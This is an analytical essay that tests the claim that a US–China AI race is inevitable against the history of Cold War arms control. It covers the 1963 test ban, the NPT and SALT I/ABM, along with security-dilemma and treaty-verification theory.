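# Cold War nuclear arms control as evidence against the claim that an AI race is inevitable

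## Why rival powers are expected to race, and when they can agree

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but they also signed agreements to limit this competition. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, a 1968 treaty aimed to stop the bomb from spreading to more countries, and two 1972 agreements froze the number of missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Arms control is the general name for agreements between rivals to limit weapons or their testing, spread or deployment.

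People who write about artificial intelligence now cite these agreements when debating whether the United States and China can avoid a race to build the most advanced systems. Some argue that they can't. Others reply that the United States and the Soviet Union had more to fear from each other and still accepted limits. Judging that reply requires knowing why anyone expects rivals to race, a question political scientists had studied for decades before the debate about AI.

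### Anarchy and the security dilemma

The expectation that rival powers will race comes mostly from structural realism, the theory that states compete because no authority above them can protect them or enforce their agreements. Realists call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a world government, whether or not there is disorder. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its best-known form, did not attribute this competition to human wickedness. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he explained that people who compete for scarce goods with no arbiter will struggle for power whatever their characters, a point he credited to an older realist, Hans Morgenthau.

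Mearsheimer (2025) argues in *War and International Politics* that anarchy matters so much to great powers because war can destroy a state and no government can be confident of another's future intentions. The United States and China were allies against Japan in 1945, but within five years the United States was friendly with Japan and hostile to China. Leaders therefore prepare for war in peacetime, and when prosperity and survival conflict, they nearly always choose survival.

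Their preparations create the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make another less safe, so both arm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with ordinary life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. His clearest example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British concluded that it could only be meant for attacking them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but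 thinks the British overlooked how their own navy looked from Germany.

Jervis used two games to describe such situations. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each hunter will stay at his post only if he expects the rest to stay too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two rational players who meet only once will therefore both defect, and both will be worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation becomes possible if they expect to meet repeatedly.

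Jervis also found written examples of officials reasoning this way. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared three cases on the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds a railway alone, Russia builds one alone, or both build. The memorandum favoured building but, as he pointed out, never mentioned the case in which neither side built.

### The inevitability claim

The inevitability claim applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that rivalry between great powers makes a race unavoidable. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, gives a stark version of the claim, in which whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) gains supremacy over the loser. Everyone shares the risk of catastrophe but only the winner gets the prize, so according to the commentary "both players are compelled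 to race" and "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

American advocates of racing rely on a similar argument, which Katzke and Futerman (2024) analyse and criticise in *The Manhattan Trap*. Its first premise is that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared that advantage to nuclear weapons, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI. If governments also understand the stakes and put survival first, coming second looks intolerable. Katzke and Futerman observe that the military premise requires capability to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and to defeat the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.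 They also think the same premises favour mutual restraint.

The claim that an AI race is inevitable can mean that restraint is impossible (the strong form) or that it is unlikely unless certain conditions hold (the weak form), and people who make the claim often switch between the two. The Lowy commentary sounds like the strong form for most of its length, yet it ends by calling for "a fundamental restructuring of the game itself", which would be pointless if nobody could restructure it. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). His observation supports the weak form, but the absence of an agreement in June 2026 is poor evidence that none could ever exist.

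If the strong form of the claim rests on rivalry alone, one real agreement between serious rivals is enough to refute it. The weak form is consistent with any number of agreements, so testing it requires knowing what made them possible.

### Realists who expect agreement

Even pessimistic realists do not defend the strong form of the claim in their careful statements. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, treats competition among great powers as endemic, and the magazine India's World quotes him as writing that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete". But in the 2025 article he grants that great powers cooperate, mainly when their interests coincide and cooperation does not harm their security. His first example is the joint American and Soviet effort against the spread of nuclear weapons. He adds that such cooperation always takes place in the shadow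 of security competition. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes that great powers always face the dilemma and that it "almost invariably" causes them to compete. Both positions are compatible with a treaty on a particular weapon between states that continue to compete in everything else.

Jervis had already asked what makes cooperation more likely, and he put most weight on how much a state loses if its partner cheats. A state that a surprise attack cannot destroy can wait to see what its rival does, but one that might not survive the first betrayal has to arm on suspicion. For Jervis, the best situation is one in which a state loses little if its partner cheats but a great deal if cooperation collapses. The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb was about this vulnerability. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a margin to survive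 a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain". Advocates of an AI race now make the supporters' argument.

In his 1994 essay "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help", Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, accepted Waltz's picture of anarchy and of states that look after themselves, but denied that competition follows from it. Glaser (2024) restated the reasoning in *Fear Factor*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. New weapons may add to a state's military capability, but they also frighten the rival, whose response can leave the first state less safe than before. A government that cares only about its own security must therefore compare the risk of the rival cheating on an agreed limit with the risk of an unrestricted race. Sometimes the race is the greater risk, and signing an agreement is then in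 the government's own interest.

Glaser's main example is the ABM Treaty, the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Such defences can be threatening because a country that can block retaliation can strike first without being hit back. By giving them up, the superpowers accepted mutual vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first, and avoided a race between missile shields and the missiles needed to break through them. His other example is a failure. Both countries deployed MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at its own target, which made America's land-based missiles more vulnerable. He thinks both countries would have been more secure if neither had deployed them.

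The MIRV case lends some support to Mearsheimer's objection, made in *Security Studies* to Glaser's later book on the same theme, that the theory is normative and does not explain what states do. It sets out what governments ought to do, and governments often do something else. This seems fair as a complaint about prediction, but it does not defend the strong inevitability claim against Glaser, who needs only to show that restraint can serve a selfish state under anarchy. Glaser is not always optimistic, either. A state can be greedy as well as frightened, in which case a rival's restraint may tempt it to take advantage, and over Taiwan he sees only bad options for the United States.

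### What makes a deal hold

If limits can make both sides safer, as Glaser argues, rivals should agree on them often, but they don't. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a state can always prove its honesty by allowing inspections. They ask why states so often refuse to do so.

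Their answer begins with two ways of checking a deal. A closed deal relies on what the monitoring state can learn by itself. It can use spies, intercepted messages and national technical means, the diplomats' term for a state's own satellites, seismographs and other sensors that check a treaty without entering the other state's territory. An open deal needs the monitored state's cooperation, for instance in allowing on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit to check compliance.

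Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the watcher catches the other side cheating, the deal ends and both go back to behaving as they would have without it, which may mean an arms race or a war. In simplified notation, a closed deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight the states give to the next period compared with the present one. λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects arming that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus from the deal, which is everything the two sides save by avoiding a race or a war. G is what the cheater gains from being armed rather than punished, and k is the cost of arming.

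The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is a chance λ of gaining G in the next period in return for giving up k now. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. The watcher can offer at most the whole surplus S as a reward for honesty, and the cheater forfeits it if the arming succeeds, which everybody then sees, or if it has not yet succeeded and the watcher finds out. The total probability of forfeiting it is λ + τ(1 − λ).

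To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let δ = 0.95, S = 2, G = 9 and k = 0.05, with λ initially 0.1.

| Chance that arming succeeds (λ) | Chance of detection (τ) | Expected loss from cheating | Temptation to cheat | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.81 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.29 | 1.66 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.75 | 1.66 | Yes |

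With λ at 0.1, the deal becomes possible once τ passes about 0.36. The top two rows differ only in the quality of detection. The states' goals, their trust in each other and the gain from successful cheating are the same in both. A new satellite could therefore make an impossible treaty workable without easing the rivalry.

In the lower rows, arming works faster. Doubling λ, with everything else fixed, raises the threshold for τ to about 0.84. The argument that AI powers will race assumes a decisive military advantage, which is a very large G, and a sudden leap in capability, which means a high λ. Both raise the standard that monitoring has to meet, but they don't determine whether monitoring can meet it.

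Monitoring in the model is more reliable than in the real world, because it sometimes misses cheating but never produces a false alarm. The model also allows only one side to arm, but Coe and Vaynman extend it to two arming states in an online appendix and get similar results.

If a state's own sensors are too weak to monitor a closed deal, inspectors could provide the missing information. Coe and Vaynman prove that if opening up to inspection did not weaken a state militarily, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough inspection, the inspecting state would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing.

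Opening up usually does have a drawback, known as the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. An agreement that relies on inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or arm against the weak points it has found, than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

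The trade-off is worse for some weapons and countries than for others. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear bombs are large, slow and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that could be done at many military bases, so enforcing a ban on it would mean opening all of them to inspectors. Arms control is also harder when weapons resemble civilian equipment, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. A secretive state has more to lose from any given inspection than an open one.

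Coe and Vaynman test the idea against historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They think it did this because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured anyone, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections, and Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of those years covered only the building of large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War, when most superpower agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

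## 1954 to 1972: how the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I were reached

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits this pattern, because each government could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. But the negotiators settled for it only after they had spent almost five years trying to ban underground tests as well, and had failed because they couldn't agree on inspections.

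### The test ban and the inspection dispute

Public pressure for a test ban came from fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that above-ground nuclear explosions can spread over great distances. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The superpowers' early proposals were mostly propaganda, as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. In May 1955 the Soviet Union offered a test ban as part of a plan that would also have closed every foreign military base, which Washington could not accept while it was defending West Germany. President Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, but only on the conditions that both sides also stop producing material for bombs and admit international inspectors, which Moscow was certain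 to refuse.

Eisenhower also faced opposition at home from weapons scientists and military leaders, who feared that the Soviets would cheat their way to superiority. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under the next president, John F. Kennedy, later recalled a warning from the military that the Soviets might test bombs behind the moon. To find out how well monitors could detect cheating, Eisenhower convened an international conference of experts, which met for two months in the summer of 1958. The experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a ban on all tests, and they recommended an international organisation that could send inspectors where necessary. Moscow had already declared that it would stop testing if nobody else tested. Supported by these findings, Eisenhower agreed to negotiate and to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. The United States,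 Britain and the Soviet Union then carried out no full-scale test for nearly three years, although no treaty required this.

The negotiations soon stalled over inspection because underground tests were hard to identify from abroad. An explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that the wind can carry across borders, where a rival can sample it, as the United States did when it discovered the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. An underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock, so other countries had to rely on seismographs, which at the time could not always tell a test from an earthquake. Coe and Vaynman describe on-site inspections as the American and British answer to these ambiguous cases.

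In the test ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about how many on-site inspections a year each country would allow. A chronology in TIME lists the main offers. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union three. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their proposal to seven, and the Soviets were again willing to consider two or three.

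The gap of four or five visits a year was hard to close because the two governments were worried about different things. The Americans wanted enough inspections to deter cheating, while the Soviets thought that any inspector might come home with military secrets. Coe and Vaynman found an archived 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which concluded that Moscow mainly feared giving away targets for a strike on its nuclear forces. They also point out that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica in 1959. It had no missiles there, which suggests that Moscow objected to what inspectors might see rather than to inspection itself.

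Meanwhile, the test ban talks had made no progress since May 1960, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The Soviet Union ended the informal halt to testing in September 1961, and the United States followed with underground tests the same month and atmospheric tests in April 1962. That year the four nuclear powers, which now included France, conducted a record 178 tests.

A ban limited to the atmosphere would have avoided the quarrel over inspections. The United States offered something similar in February 1960, as the first phase of a wider treaty, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961. The Soviet Union would accept only a complete ban. So a deal that each side could verify for itself was available more than three years before anyone signed it. Good monitoring made the treaty possible, but it can't explain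 why Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, changed his mind in 1963.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 partly explains the test ban. After coming close to nuclear war, the American and Soviet governments both wanted to reduce tension. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) adds that failure in Cuba had persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was not working. On 2 July 1963 he announced that he would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea.

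The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, arrived in Moscow with instructions to get the widest ban he could. According to the *Editorial Note* on the talks by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections at their first meeting, on 15 July, and said he would permit none. Kimball and Boese report that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Members of the American delegation tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew, who understood underground testing, but nobody answered. Harriman and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, stated for the record that they would have preferred a complete ban, then negotiated a limited one, which the delegations initialled on 25 July.

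In a cable of 18 July, Harriman wrote that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was his struggle with the Chinese Communists for leadership of the communist movement. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the test ban, which China would not join, to isolate China by getting as many other countries as possible to sign. The issue mattered greatly to poorer nations. Harriman called this a theory he was beginning to piece together, and it remains an American diplomat's guess about Soviet motives. If he was right, rivalry with a third country helped to produce the agreement.

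West Germany gave Moscow another reason to sign the test ban. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, argues that Soviet pressure on West Berlin in these years came largely from fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, believed that the Soviets might treat a West German bomb as grounds for war. A promise not to test in the open makes it much harder for a country to develop a bomb. The treaty therefore came with an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone.

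Kennedy also appealed to self-interest when he argued for the treaty in public. He said it would reduce fallout and slow the spread of the bomb, and called it "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race", the same comparison of risks that Glaser later recommended. McNamara went further and told the Senate that the treaty might increase America's nuclear superiority, because American scientists were better at testing underground.

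Kennedy won the grudging support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October 1963. Leaving underground tests out of the ban had resolved the inspection problem in the Moscow talks and helped Kennedy win support at home, but it also let both countries go on developing weapons.

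### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The great majority of classified and academic studies between 1949 and 1964 considered the further spread of nuclear weapons inevitable, according to a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, cites the survey in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that collects forecasts from the period. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret study by McNamara, who expected eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

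Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list built the bomb, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its six warheads. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built one, though all of them could have. Robichaud thinks the forecasters went wrong by assuming that the barriers were technological, when most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against building the bomb.

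Fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than forecast, which counts against inferring from a technology's power that every capable state must acquire it. It is weaker evidence that treaties limited the spread. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lacked both universal membership and effective verification in its early years, and Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence. Alliances, export controls and the threat of sanctions did much to limit the spread. The forecasts may also have helped by frightening the superpowers into acting.

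China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, frightened both the American and Soviet governments. The CIA had described China as "near the margin of bare subsistence", and if such a poor country could build the bomb, others could follow. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, warned President Lyndon Johnson's administration that the United States would lose influence in Asia and the Middle East as regional powers armed themselves. It also thought Germany was unlikely to abstain for long if poorer countries built the bomb. Cameron finds similar worries in Moscow. Both governments also had reason to fear that a nuclear war between smaller states would drag them in. They therefore shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty they wanted would not require either of them to give up any of its own.

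West Germany was again the main obstacle. Washington had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several countries, to give the West Germans some part in NATO's nuclear planning while keeping an American veto over the weapons. Moscow would not agree to a treaty until the Americans renounced the idea. Johnson was reluctant to drop it, and the deadlock lasted until the second half of 1966, when continued Chinese tests and signs that India was moving towards a bomb pushed both sides to compromise. The Americans quietly abandoned the fleet and offered West Germany a permanent seat on a NATO consultative body, the Nuclear Planning Group. The Soviets stopped demanding wording that would have banned NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied crews trained to deliver American bombs in wartime. The negotiators left the treaty's language on this point loose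 enough for each government to accept.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had to offer something to the countries that would forgo the bomb. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on, while the others promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the states without nuclear weapons would get help with civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith".

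The non-nuclear states got less in return than it sounds. The disarmament commitment had no timetable and did not require the nuclear powers to conclude any agreement. Cameron cites research by Dane Swango showing that countries could still obtain civilian technology outside the treaty, and that the United States was wary of giving members extra help. Matthew Harries, whom Cameron also cites, offers a better explanation of why so many countries signed. Enough of them valued their neighbours' promise not to build the bomb more than disarmament by the superpowers, and the article on disarmament made second-class status easier to accept.

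Moscow had fiercely resisted even a handful of visits, so their acceptance of inspectors needs explaining. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute it to nuclear technology's distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and its integration, meaning how widely a state uses it across its armed forces and economy. Its distinguishability is low, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so checking it takes intrusive inspection. But its integration is also low, so inspectors see little else of military value and the security risk of admitting them is tolerable.

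The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempted the nuclear powers from compulsory inspection. The Soviet Union had refused three visits a year in 1963, but it could support inspections five years later because they would take place at other countries' plants. Inspectors there worked mainly from what each government chose to declare. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970 without India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil or South Africa. China and France stayed out for decades, and West Germany did not ratify it until 1975.

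### SALT I

Limiting the superpowers' own missiles was harder. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both countries' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviets rejected the inspections, as they usually did. But Coe and Vaynman show that American officials didn't really want them either. Inspectors checking the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere might have learned sensitive details of American designs. The officials concluded that no deal was possible, because factory inspections were against American interests and they could not judge Soviet compliance without them.

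Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made the idea workable. Cameras in orbit could reliably photograph a silo, the fixed underground structure from which a land-based missile is launched, but not the missile inside it. The negotiators therefore switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers. SALT I, the US–Soviet talks of 1969 to 1972, produced an agreement that was much like the failed freeze but involved no inspectors.

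The comparison is suggestive, but the nuclear balance had changed as well as the satellites. In 1964 a freeze would have locked the Soviet Union into inferiority, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. The Encyclopedia.com entry *SALT Treaties* dates the first American proposal for talks to December 1966 and says that the Soviets put off an answer until 1968, when they could see numerical parity coming. American reconnaissance satellites had been flying since 1960, so the United States already had some ability to monitor Soviet forces in 1964, and that ability later improved. An agreement probably required both satellites good enough for Washington to accept a freeze without inspectors and a Soviet arsenal close enough to parity for Moscow to want one.

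Other events repeatedly delayed the talks. According to the Office of the Historian's official history, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Johnson in June 1967 that little was possible while turmoil continued in Vietnam and the Middle East. A year later he agreed to negotiate, and the two leaders announced it on 1 July 1968, the day of the NPT signing. On 19 August the Soviets invited Johnson to Leningrad. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August, but Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the 20th. Johnson kept trying to arrange a meeting until December, by which time the president-elect, Richard Nixon, had let Moscow know that he objected. The invasion and the change of president delayed the talks by more than a year, but both governments remained interested, and negotiations opened in November 1969.

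The Soviet Union's position improved as the talks went on. According to the State Department's account, which Atomic Archive reprints as *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the negotiations, while the United States had added no launchers since 1967. Nixon wanted to stop this build-up and hoped to use an American missile defence system as leverage, but public anger over Vietnam made this difficult. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for the system by a single vote, and Nixon could not count on Congress to pay for an expensive race. The Soviets feared superior American defence technology, and the historian Vladislav Zubok thinks they also wanted to use their new missiles to gain international prestige. In May 1971 the two governments settled on a trade that combined a treaty on defences with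 "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

These motives complicate Glaser's use of the ABM Treaty as an example of rational restraint. He is right that the treaty preserved mutual vulnerability, and Nixon publicly defended it in similar terms. But Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts and signed because Congress had left him without a better option. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the treaty's supporters were pursuing disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. On this view, two governments can agree to a limit without agreeing on its purpose, and one or both may hope to gain an advantage from it.

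Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty prohibited each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles in each. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers on land and at sea in 1972, so 200 Soviet interceptors could not have prevented retaliation even if every one had hit its target. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The treaty also banned the development of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

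The Interim Agreement was to last five years. Its text gives no totals for ICBMs but forbids either side to start building more fixed launchers after 1 July 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* and the State Department's account both put the resulting American total at 1,054 launchers, while Cameron gives 1,056.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
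| Fixed ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum if they replaced older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Both agreements relied for verification on "national technical means", which were each party's own satellites and other sensors. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. This was a considerable change for the Soviet Union, which had rejected Eisenhower's "open skies" plan for mutual inspection flights in 1955 and shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. The two sides also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where they could privately raise suspicions about each other's compliance.

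Senator Henry Jackson and other critics in Washington fiercely attacked the unequal totals in the table, but those totals leave out much of the American arsenal. The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States led. It also did not cover mobile ICBM launchers, which are harder than silos to count by satellite. The United States had wanted to ban mobile launchers but dropped the demand six days before the signing, stating that it would regard any deployment of them as inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

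The most important omission was MIRVs. A photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so a limit on MIRVs would have been difficult to verify by satellite. The Nixon administration was also reluctant to give up a technology in which the United States was ahead. It told critics that the country would still lead in warheads when the agreement expired in 1977, with around 3,200 on its MIRVed missiles. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, insisted on new weapons, and the administration pressed on with a larger ICBM, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Kennedy had won the military's support for the test ban in much the same way.

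## 1972 to 2026: what became of the treaties, and how writers on AI use them

Because the 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs, both countries could add warheads while their launcher numbers stayed frozen. America's Minuteman III missile carried three warheads. The largest Soviet missile, known in the West as the SS-18, carried up to ten, so the 308 silos that held it could launch about 3,000. In 1972 the United States had roughly 5,700 warheads and bombs for its long-range missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union had about 2,500. By September 1990, according to data the two governments compiled for a later treaty, each had more than 10,000.

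### How long the limits lasted

The superpowers eventually limited warheads as well. The Interim Agreement ran out in 1977, and the Senate never approved its successor, SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979. But in 1991, nineteen years after the Interim Agreement froze launchers, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut warheads, restricting each side to 6,000 under its counting rules. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

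The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that had not yet taken effect and would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences. Glaser credits the ABM Treaty with preventing this kind of competition, which took a long time to develop after the American withdrawal. In the meantime, both countries kept reducing their deployed warheads.

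New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. A few months after the expiry, the NPT's 2026 review conference failed, as those of 2015 and 2022 had.

The NPT and the Partial Test Ban Treaty remain in force. China and France never signed the test ban, but France moved its tests underground after 1974 and China did so after 1980, and nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. The agreements that have lasted are the ones that restricted the superpowers least. Under both treaties they could keep and improve their arsenals, whereas the limits on the arsenals themselves have all lapsed or ended in withdrawal. Still, the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, which is far too long to dismiss as a brief pause in a race.

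### What writers on AI take from the treaties

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) draws partly on the nuclear record to answer the many observers who expect states to race to build military AI. He argues that a norm against a weapon can slow its spread once states have built the norm into institutions, and that epistemic communities, organised groups of experts who share an understanding of a technical problem, can get arms control started.

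The ABM Treaty gives some support to the point about experts. In June 1967 Kosygin rejected the American suggestion that missile defences were dangerous, because he saw nothing wrong with a country protecting its people. Five years later his government gave up most of its right to build such defences. In between, American and Soviet scientists had argued about missile defence at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of researchers from both blocs. But Soviet fear of American defence technology would explain the change about as well, and it is hard to tell how much the scientists mattered.

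Others have cited the treaties as evidence that enemies can share interests. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, wrote that even while racing, Washington and Moscow discovered "islands of shared interests", such as keeping the bomb away from other states and preventing its unauthorised use. Henry Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser during SALT I, and Graham Allison is a Harvard political scientist. They thought that the United States and China, as the only two countries able to train the most advanced AI systems, had only a short time to act. They urged President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to talk privately about AI arms control and to appoint a joint advisory group of scientists. In the long run, they wanted an international agency comparable to the IAEA.

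Yet Kissinger and Allison also accepted much of the inevitability claim. They dismissed proposals to pause or abolish advanced AI because, they argued, no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They hoped instead to limit the most dangerous advances and applications. Their generalisation seems too strong, because the ABM Treaty stopped both sides from developing several kinds of missile defence that each had reason to fear in the other's hands. Their argument about time is stronger. The test ban and SALT I each took years to negotiate, and they doubted that AI would leave time for talks that long.

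Katzke and Futerman rely less on the treaties than on the logic of the race. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but argue that trying to build it first would endanger the country that tried. A rival with nuclear weapons would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons. The racing country could escape this danger only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. If the project survived, its makers would have to control a system capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces, after a race that had discouraged caution. If they did control it, whoever held it could also dominate the country's own politics.

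As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a government values winning at 10, an agreement in which nobody builds superintelligence at 6, and failure at 0. To win, it has to avoid a war, keep control of the system and preserve its own constitution. If it has an 80 per cent chance of managing each, given that it has managed the ones before, its chance of managing all three is about 51 per cent. Racing is then worth 5.1, less than the agreement. At 90 per cent each, racing is worth 7.3, more than the agreement.

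In the 80 per cent case, the government would keep an agreement if it trusted others to do the same, which is Jervis's Stag Hunt. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the real situation. In the 90 per cent case, the government would rather race even if everyone else held back, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is, and an official who thinks the engineers will keep control has little reason to accept it. The argument is still a good answer to people who describe superintelligence as all-powerful when they argue for building it and as manageable when they discuss the risks.

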